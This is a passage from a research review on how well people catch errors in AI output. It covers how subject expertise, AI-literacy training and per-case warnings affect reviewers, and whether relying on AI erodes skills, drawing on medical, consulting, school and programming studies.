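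Anthropic suggests that people may see less reason to question work that looks finished, or that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface. The most serious complication is that people may have checked the output elsewhere. A programmer who copied Claude's code into another window and tested it for an hour would appear not to have checked it.

The index also doesn't record whether Claude was right. A user who challenges a correct answer shows the same behaviour as one who finds a mistake, so nobody can use the index to calculate a catch rate or a false-alarm rate, or to identify good reviewers. It is still good evidence of what people do in a conversation.

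People's prompts can also give the wrong impression of what they know, so choosing reviewers by them could easily favour the wrong people. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes a study in which people took a test with an AI assistant. Novices' questions were longer, contained more jargon and looked more expert, because novices often copied the wording of the test. Experts mainly used the assistant to confirm their own answers, and they were more likely to recognise and ignore its hallucinations.

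### What users find difficult about checking

Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026) draws on interviews with 129 people who had registered for a course on using AI, conducted by an AI interviewer powered by Claude. Sixty-two mentioned a barrier to judging Claude's work, most often a lack of subject knowledge. The researchers had expected time pressure to be the most common barrier. Some participants without a technical background said Claude had led them through software projects in which they couldn't tell good code from bad. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to evaluate Claude's advice.

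Most participants were experienced users. Of the 95 who answered the survey question, 63 used AI every day, and 62 had used it for at least six months. Many of these experienced users were still limited by gaps in their subject knowledge, which suggests that experience with the tool does not make up for such gaps.

The interviews can't show how common the problem is. The participants chose to take a course and then to be interviewed, and only 94 finished. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 62 named each barrier. Claude first sorted the answers, and a person reviewed at least 10% of the interviews behind each theme.

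People can also report only the barriers they notice. Someone who asks about gardening knows they aren't a gardener, but someone who has never heard that Claude can invent a quotation won't mention it. Subject knowledge may therefore come first partly because people can more easily tell when they lack it than when they don't know how the tool fails. The participants' confidence fits the first half of this explanation. They rated themselves 3.9 out of 5 for knowing when to check, 3.7 for judging whether an answer was correct and 3.5 for judging whether it was complete.

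The interviews also offer some evidence that skill with AI tools helps reviewers catch errors. Participants gave 18 substantial accounts of an error they had missed, and half of these people said the error had changed how they worked. Some began having Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation. Others split long tasks into steps and approved each one, or had one AI agent check another's work. None of these changes gave them new subject knowledge. Even a reviewer who doesn't know the subject can compare a recommendation with a quotation from its source, but might not see that the source itself is unreliable.

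About half of the participants (51%) checked Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a document, a test or another person. This may be the main way people review work they couldn't have produced. They don't need to know the answer if they know where to find it, but choosing a suitable source also takes some subject knowledge.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical researchers have compared people with very different amounts of subject experience on the same cases. The best-known example is the 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product.

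Radiologists had to assign each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a scan looks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the AI system's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with commercial software. Cerebral aneurysms are bulges in the brain's blood vessels that can kill if they burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's findings and once without. In ten of the scans, the software had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

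| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | False aneurysm rated "certainly not present", without AI | The same, after seeing the AI's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions on the mammograms were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. A hospital that had watched them work only with a reliable system would have seen almost no difference between them.

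Even so, the very experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* states that the figures of around 80% come from mammograms with correct advice, not from radiologists working alone.

Kim and colleagues had each radiologist read the same scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 after it had falsely marked one. Very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 either way.

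Each group had only three radiologists, so this doesn't prove that very experienced readers are immune. The aneurysm task may also have helped them, because the software marked a spot on the scan where a specialist could look and recognise an ordinary loop in a blood vessel. A suggested BI-RADS category, by contrast, is a judgment of the whole mammogram, and there may be no particular spot that shows it to be wrong.

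The software misled the inexperienced readers, but it also helped them the most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of research on clinicians working with AI, also cites evidence that non-specialists and junior doctors may both benefit from AI and be more likely to accept its advice uncritically. A hospital might reasonably give inexperienced readers the software, but it shouldn't rely on them to catch the software's mistakes.

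Experience had a similar effect in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, where doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with simulated AI advice that was right 86% of the time. Medical students followed wrong advice the most, and the least experienced doctors were next. The most experienced doctors were the most accurate when given the advice.

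These studies measured years of practice or level of training, which are proxies for subject knowledge, just as months of AI use are a proxy for tool skill. The proxies for subject knowledge are probably better, because training usually involves study and feedback. A radiology resident, for example, studies for exams, reads scans under supervision and often learns what a scan really showed. Most chatbot users get no comparable training or feedback.

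### Experts who miss errors

An expert can also make the same mistake as the AI system. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI system produced suggested diagnoses during consultations, but doctors could see them in only some of the consultations. When the system's suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations where they could see it and in 19 of the 47 where they couldn't.

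The difference was not statistically significant, so it might be due to chance. But the 19 cases show that doctors and AI systems can independently make the same mistake, and an expert is unlikely to catch an error they would have made alone. More subject knowledge could help reviewers catch such errors, but more skill with the AI system probably wouldn't.

In other cases, experts know enough to catch the error but don't look for it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave their jobs. The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute.

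On its own, the agent tended to construct the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. This is like defining good students as those who do their homework, and then finding that homework predicts who is a good student. The resulting model's apparent accuracy of more than 90% was therefore meaningless.

Fifteen participants produced a working model. Eleven of them, 7 of the 9 novices and 4 of the 6 experts, had the circular error in their models and did not notice it. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were expert data scientists.

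Experts also understood their finished work better, averaging 51% on questions about the data and the model, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One had handed the job to several agents and ran out of time before reading the result. Ma and colleagues conclude that expertise seems "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding. "Necessary" is a strong word for a study of 20 people, especially since some novices showed partial understanding.

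The study's measure of expertise also mixed subject knowledge with tool experience. It combined participants' experience and confidence in seven areas of data science with how often they worked in those areas, with and without AI. A quarter of the questions were therefore about tool experience, so the study can't separate the two.

Afterwards, the participants reviewed a flawed analysis without any AI. Most noticed errors that were visible in the text, and 70% saw that the analysis had wrongly excluded people who didn't use the product it was about. But nobody noticed the problem with a passage that explained what a negative relationship would mean, even though the reported correlation was −0.005. The experts surely knew that −0.005 is practically zero, but to find the error they had to compare the passage with the number, and apparently none of them did.

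Doctors may not learn to make such comparisons just by seeing an AI system fail. According to *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions. If so, subject experts won't automatically learn on the job how AI systems fail.

### Experts who reject correct output

A reviewer with strong subject knowledge might catch more errors only because they trust the AI less, in which case they would also reject more of its correct output. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which experts tend to discount even good advice, while novices tend to follow even bad advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

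The evidence on this is mixed. In the ear infection study, medical students and the least experienced doctors most often failed to change a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. They were worse at recognising both good and bad advice. The very experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study resisted the false findings and still found nearly all the real aneurysms. Subject knowledge can evidently make people better at telling right output from wrong, not just more sceptical.

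A comparison in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* shows how hard it can be to separate the two. The participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations, though on average they trusted these less than the correct ones. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on wrong advice, but relied little on either. The dermatologists may have known more about their cases, or they may just have preferred their own opinion. The tasks also differed, since the dermatologists classified images and the participants in the other study read short written cases.

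*EduPanel* (2026), a paper on an AI system that assesses teaching videos, reports both a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, which makes it easier to tell knowledge from general scepticism. Experts checked the system's assessments, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment caught 49% but wrongly flagged about 26% of the correct assertions, so the experts were better at telling right from wrong on their material, despite their lower catch rate.

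The two tasks are too different to show that the experts were better reviewers in general. The experts' figures also depend on the cutoff for flagging an assessment, which was an expert agreement rating of 2 or below. A higher cutoff would probably have raised both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

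## What training in AI tools does to checking

The doctors and programmers in those studies already differed beforehand, so comparing them can't show exactly why some caught more errors than others. Experiments on training can show this more clearly. If researchers train a random half of a group and that half then catches more errors than the other half, the training is probably why.

The effect of training on checking depends largely on what the researchers teach. Some training shows people how to get results from an AI system, for example by wording an instruction well, giving examples or asking for a revision. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* describes a module of this kind, in which secondary pupils practise prompting in set scenarios. Other training covers how AI systems go wrong and how to check their work. A programmer could finish a course on prompting without learning that coding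 agents sometimes mishandle boundaries.

To separate the effects of training in prompting and training in fault-finding, researchers could teach one group to prompt, another to find faults, a third to do both and a fourth to do neither, then measure each group's catch rate and false-alarm rate. They have mostly run simpler experiments, often with courses that mix the two.

### Consultants who learned to prompt

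An experiment at Boston Consulting Group comes closest to testing prompting by itself. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic business tasks to 758 of the firm's consultants (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompt engineering, which consisted of videos and documents illustrating effective ways to use the model.

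About half of the consultants developed and marketed a new shoe, in 18 small tasks that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 could do them well. The others had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, in a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. A spreadsheet seemed to contain all the necessary data, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the instructions, the data and the interviews, it reached the wrong conclusion.

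| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Business case: correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Business case: average time | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Business case: coherence and persuasiveness out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants who received the prompting overview produced slightly better work than those who only had GPT-4. The difference was statistically significant in all of the main analyses (p = .014 to .049).

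There is strong evidence that access to GPT-4 made consultants less likely to get the business case right, but much weaker evidence that the overview lowered their accuracy further. Among consultants with AI, the share of correct answers was 10.6 percentage points lower in the group that received the overview. The p-value was between .082 and .095, which misses the usual 5% threshold. With 125 consultants in one group and 119 in the other, the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 22 points to a rise of about 1.

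The experiment is evidence that a short lesson in prompting doesn't make people much better at catching an AI system's mistakes, at least on a case like this one, though it doesn't establish that learning to prompt makes them worse.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues think the consultants relied too much on GPT-4, but they don't separately explain why the group with the overview scored lower. Perhaps the overview made consultants more willing to trust GPT-4's output on the business case, so they checked it less. This group finished the case almost five minutes sooner than the group that only had GPT-4, and that difference was statistically significant (p = .022 or lower). Consultants had to read the interviews carefully to find the right answer, which takes time. The overview doesn't seem to have made people faster in general, because the group that received it was, if anything, a little slower on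 the shoe tasks. But the researchers only timed the whole task, so they can't distinguish consultants who skipped the checking from those who finished early because they wrote better prompts.

The business case also tested more than checking, because the consultants had to produce a recommendation rather than judge one. They could get the right answer by noticing GPT-4's mistake, or by preventing it by directing GPT-4 to the important parts of the interviews. The researchers had designed the case to require this sort of guidance, so it should have rewarded tool skill. That makes the low score of the group with the overview more surprising, but a few videos and documents may not teach much tool skill.

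Experience of the work was more clearly associated with getting the case right. Consultants with a year or less at the firm were about 12 points less likely to give the correct recommendation than their longer-serving colleagues, after adjustment for several other factors. This fits the evidence that subject knowledge helps reviewers. But the figure includes consultants who worked without AI, so it may reflect experienced consultants' skill at business cases rather than at checking GPT-4.

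The experiment also shows how AI can make the next reviewer's job harder. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and reasoning. Wrong recommendations by consultants without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10, and access to GPT-4 raised that score by 1.4 to 1.8 points. A manager who judged these recommendations by how well they read would have been more likely to approve a wrong one if its author had used AI.

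Current AI systems are much better than the 2023 version of GPT-4, and one might solve this case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect the boundary between what AI can and can't do to keep moving. Advice about prompting could therefore stay useful longer than people's sense of which tasks to check.

### Teaching pupils about mistakes

Lessons about the faults of AI systems sound more useful to a reviewer than lessons about prompting. Two studies in schools tested lessons about these faults, and their findings seem to conflict on whether the lessons work.

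In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high-school seniors to a control group or to a group that received a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text didn't significantly reduce this. The text made students more likely to disregard correct recommendations, according to the University of Warwick's summary of the study.

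So the text seems to have raised the false-alarm rate without clearly raising the catch rate. A general warning could easily do this. Suppose a student receives ten recommendations, five of them wrong, and can't tell which. If a warning persuades the student to reject two more at random, on average one will be wrong and the other right. To do better, the student needs a way to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, which for a maths puzzle usually means working through the maths.

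Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, report more encouraging results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong, and they discussed common problems in AI answers. Then, in small groups, they received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

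Two days later, the pupils who had attended the workshop and a comparison group used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. The researchers had left important information out of half of the prompts without telling the pupils. To take an invented example, a worksheet might ask why a metal spoon left in hot soup feels hotter than a wooden one, while the prompt asks only why spoons get hot. Given such a prompt, the chatbot would tend to give a generic or incomplete answer.

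| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | High-school seniors | 116 pupils, typically aged 13 to 15 |
| Teaching | A text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use | A two-hour workshop with practice in prompting and judging answers |
| Comparison | Random assignment | School timetables decided which classes attended |
| Fault to notice | A wrong answer to a maths puzzle | Missing information in a prompt, and the poor answer that followed |
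| Main result | No significant reduction in the use of wrong answers | Less use of vague prompts and more follow-up questions |

Pupils who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the vague prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They also used slightly fewer of the good prompts, 74.4% compared with 79.2%.

The difference between the groups for good prompts could easily be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues also combined the two rates into one measure of how well pupils told vague prompts from good ones, and the groups did not differ significantly on it (p = .150). The workshop seems to have made pupils more willing to reject prompts, but it is less clear whether it made them better at choosing which ones to reject.

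Tool skill includes noticing that a prompt is vague and writing a better one, but a reviewer has to judge the answer. Clerc and colleagues also asked pupils whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Both groups judged answers more accurately after good prompts than after vague ones, and the difference was larger among pupils who had attended the workshop. This suggests that the workshop mainly helped them recognise good answers, which would lower their false-alarm rate, and did less to help them catch bad ones.

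The largest effect was on follow-up questions. After using a vague prompt, pupils from the workshop asked the chatbot another question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. The workshop pupils may have noticed that something was missing, or the workshop may just have taught them to keep asking. This comparison covers only vague prompts, so it can't show whether they also asked unnecessary questions after good answers. Pupils who asked more follow-up questions tended to write better final answers in the workshop group but not in the other group, so the workshop may have improved the questions as well as making them more common.

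Pupils who had attended the workshop gave only modestly better final answers, scoring an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the others. The groups may have differed from the start, since nobody assigned the pupils at random or measured their ability in science beforehand. The researchers also had to exclude 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 who didn't finish all six problems.

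The two studies may have reached different results for several reasons. The workshop included practice and probably took longer than reading a text. The pupils in France were also younger. But the most important difference may be what the researchers measured. Pupils in the workshop practised comparing a prompt with a goal, and the test two days later asked them to make the same comparison on new subjects. A text about ChatGPT's limitations doesn't give students a comparable way to check a maths puzzle.

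If this is right, the studies don't contradict each other. A short lesson can teach pupils to notice some faults, especially those they can see without knowing the answer, but it may not help them spot errors that require knowledge of the subject. Clerc and colleagues say the workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources. A direct test would be to give pupils the workshop and then show them wrong answers to maths puzzles.

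Clerc and colleagues also used questionnaires to ask pupils what they thought and knew about AI. The scores had practically no correlation with the quality of the pupils' final answers (0.01). Schools and employers therefore can't rely on asking participants how much they know about AI to judge whether a course has improved their checking.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

A text or a two-hour workshop may be too short to change how people check AI output. The physicians in a 2025 trial in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered both how to use language models (their capabilities and prompt engineering) and how to evaluate their output critically.

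Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 AI-trained physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with conventional sources. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases, and the other half to receive the original, error-free recommendations. Three doctors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the suggested next steps.

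| | Without planted errors | With planted errors | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw difference is one group's average score minus the other's. The adjusted difference comes from a statistical model, which can allow for other influences on the scores, such as the difficulty of a case or a physician's experience. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily put slightly stronger ones in one group. For diagnostic reasoning, the adjusted difference is 2.4 points larger than the raw one. In effect, the model estimated that the physicians who saw planted errors would have scored slightly higher than the others if both groups had received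 the same advice.

Both figures are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the raw difference on the other three was about 23 points. Some physicians may also never have seen the errors, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises medical research for doctors. The effect on those who consulted it was presumably larger than the average suggests.

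But automation bias may not explain the whole difference. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice. A physician who recognized a wrong recommendation and ignored it would still have had to solve the case alone, while a physician in the other group could look at a correct answer. Some of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than believing bad advice. The researchers could have separated these effects with a third group that worked without ChatGPT, but the trial had none.

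The trial also can't show what the training did, because everyone had completed it. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points instead of 14, which would mean the course was very useful. Or they might have lost the same 14, or fewer if the course had made its graduates more comfortable relying on ChatGPT. The trial does show that physicians can complete 20 hours of training, some of it about evaluating AI output, and still do much worse when the output is wrong. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a certificate from such a course as proof that someone will catch errors.

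Other medical studies have the same limitation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial with 60 physicians, all of whom had training in AI. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students attended a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI before working with a chatbot. A medical school may not want to let untrained people practise with a system that makes mistakes, but researchers can still compare people who take the course now with people who take it a month later.

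### Warnings about particular cases

Because even trained physicians remained vulnerable, the same research group tried giving them more information during the task. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 72 physicians to receive ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without warnings. Each physician diagnosed six cases and could choose whether to consult the recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. According to the trial's registration, participants needed at least ten hours of training with a language model, including practice in prompting and evaluating its output.

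The warnings showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. For each case, they also showed a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of those given by three language models from different families.

Physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (p = .016). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be very small or almost twice the estimate. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on those cases. But some of it could have come from the other three cases, because a green light might stop a physician from rejecting sound advice.

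The second trial shows that the warnings helped but not how much of the problem remained, because it had no group that received only correct recommendations. Physicians lost 14 points in the earlier trial, but that trial used a different version of ChatGPT, so the 7.6 points don't establish that warnings undo about half of the damage.

The study also can't show which part of the warning helped. The rating for each case seems more promising than the benchmark result, because it gives people a reason to spend their limited time on particular cases. Someone who knows only that a system is right 90% of the time still has to work out which 10% of its answers are wrong. That also seems to be why a general text about ChatGPT's limitations did so little for the students with the maths puzzles.

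Such warnings are therefore an alternative to more hours of training, but the trial doesn't show that they can replace training altogether. All of the physicians already had some training, and they may have needed it to know how to respond to a warning light. A trial could compare the two directly by giving some physicians warnings, some extra training and some both.

Feedback might also help, as it may have for the programmers in the Dissanayake study. It shows people the mistakes they missed, while a course can only describe mistakes in general. A hospital could try this by planting errors in training cases and showing physicians which ones they accepted.

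A warning can help even a physician who has forgotten the lesson, but its accuracy depends on the systems that produce it. If all three language models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician may see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis and have even less reason to check it.

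## Whether relying on AI weakens a reviewer's own knowledge

Subject knowledge seems to help reviewers catch errors, but people usually gain and maintain it by doing the work. If an AI system does that work instead, knowledgeable reviewers at a hospital or software company could know less after a few years. Their successors might never learn the subject well.

### How the loss would happen

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. An operator who only monitors a machine gets little practice at running the process by hand, but still has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. Operators also learn how a process works by controlling it and seeing the results. Many operators at the time could supervise automated plants because they had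 once run them manually, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills.

The argument applies fairly directly to AI output. When an AI system takes over a task, people do it less often, so experienced people forget some of what they knew and beginners learn less than they would have. Both groups then recognise fewer of the system's mistakes. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may become less able to notice what a contract has left out. The author adds that better AI systems could make this worse, because people hand over more work to them.

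The argument could be wrong for several reasons. Reviewing contracts is also practice, and a lawyer who reads hundreds of them may learn things that a lawyer who drafts a few dozen doesn't. People may also spend the time they save on something equally instructive. So the argument needs to be checked against what actually happens to people's skills.

### Experienced doctors who worked with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The centres then had the system on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared only examinations done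 without AI, from the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for an average of almost 28 years.

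All four centres adopted the system, so there was no comparison group. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists other possible explanations for the drop in detection, including changes over time, differences between the patients and the season. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, still warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

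Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have changed how they searched rather than lost any knowledge. Three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like after decades of finding them. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can rely on a system's cues pay less attention to scanning every frame and more to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Another letter cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was assisting them, as if they were waiting for the system's marks. In their reply to van de Sande and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as hypothesis-generating.

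A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

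| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but that gain nearly disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations, since some did very few in the last phase.

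The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so the trial could have missed a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case their own skills would have had little reason to weaken. The trial also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the easiest to miss.

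Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. A temporary loss would fit a change in search habits better than a loss of knowledge. But most reviewers keep using the AI system, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

### Beginners who learn with AI

Beginners may never acquire the knowledge in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. All of them used Python regularly, but none had used Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant, which could write a complete, correct solution to either task. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

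The programmers who used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others (InfoQ, 2026). The AI users were only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone.

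The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group into six patterns based on how they used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
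| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who used the assistant to understand the code scored about as well as people who had no assistant, or better. But these groups are tiny (the 86% is the average of two people), and nobody assigned people to them, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with.

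Still, the table suggests why the amount of AI use is a poor guide to learning. The two people with the highest scores handed over the coding much like the four who delegated everything, and differed mainly in the questions they asked afterwards. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, similarly argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI when one has used it to support their practice and the other to avoid practising.

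*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. People used AI more when the penalty for asking was smaller, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. This could partly be because people who were struggling asked for more help.

### An attempt to prevent the loss

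If the harm comes from handing over the work, showing people when they are doing so might help. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 704 adults in Britain, who practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Some practised without AI, and the rest had an assistant that gave hints by default but gave the full answer if asked.

After each practice problem, some participants with the assistant received feedback on how they had used it, what that meant for their own practice and what to watch for next. The feedback didn't tell them to ask for less help. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had worked it out with only hints or no help, but only 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. Another group received both the feedback and the points.

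| | Practice problems where people asked for the full answer | Correct on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

People who received feedback asked for fewer full answers and did better on the test. The reward had no significant effect on either measure. It made people use the assistant less overall but didn't clearly discourage requests for full answers, which may explain why it didn't help them learn.

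The evidence that the feedback helped is fairly weak. The researchers had planned one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and got p = .030 on the final test. A two-sided test would have given about .06, just missing the usual threshold of .05. People with the plain assistant also did not do significantly worse than people without AI, so there was no clear loss for the feedback to prevent. Maier and colleagues suggest that this was because people had to ask explicitly for an answer, and fewer than 40% of those with the plain assistant ever did.

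Other cited research suggests that the harm depends on how the assistant works. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who practised maths with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse in a later exam. A version that gave guidance instead of answers prevented this loss. A meta-analysis of coding studies found no significant effect of AI on learning overall.

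### When practising with AI improves skill

In some cases, people learn more when they practise with AI. Lira (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, reports three large preregistered experiments in which people learned to write better cover letters. Participants first rewrote a bad letter and received a short lesson on five principles of good professional writing. In one experiment, with 2,238 people, some then practised with an AI tool that revised a letter according to those principles, some practised alone and some didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

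The people who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, although they had put in less effort. The advantage was just as large a day later. When other people chose which of two letters was more likely to get its writer an interview, they picked letters by people who had practised with AI 54% of the time and letters by people who had practised alone 50% of the time.

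Another experiment helps explain this result. Participants who only saw a letter that the AI had rewritten, and couldn't edit it or practise, improved as much as those who practised with the AI tool. They seem to have learned from a good example, which makes it less surprising that they learned with so little effort.

The main measure may somewhat overstate the AI tool's benefit. GPT-4o rated the letters on the same five principles that the tool had applied, so people could score well by copying the tool's style. A third experiment compared the tool with feedback from professional editors. GPT-4o gave higher ratings to letters by people who had used the tool, but readers preferred the two groups' letters equally often.

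A day later, people who had practised alone did no better than people who hadn't practised at all, so the AI tool replaced practice that was teaching them very little. In the Trio experiment, AI replaced the work of finding and fixing errors, which apparently taught people a lot.

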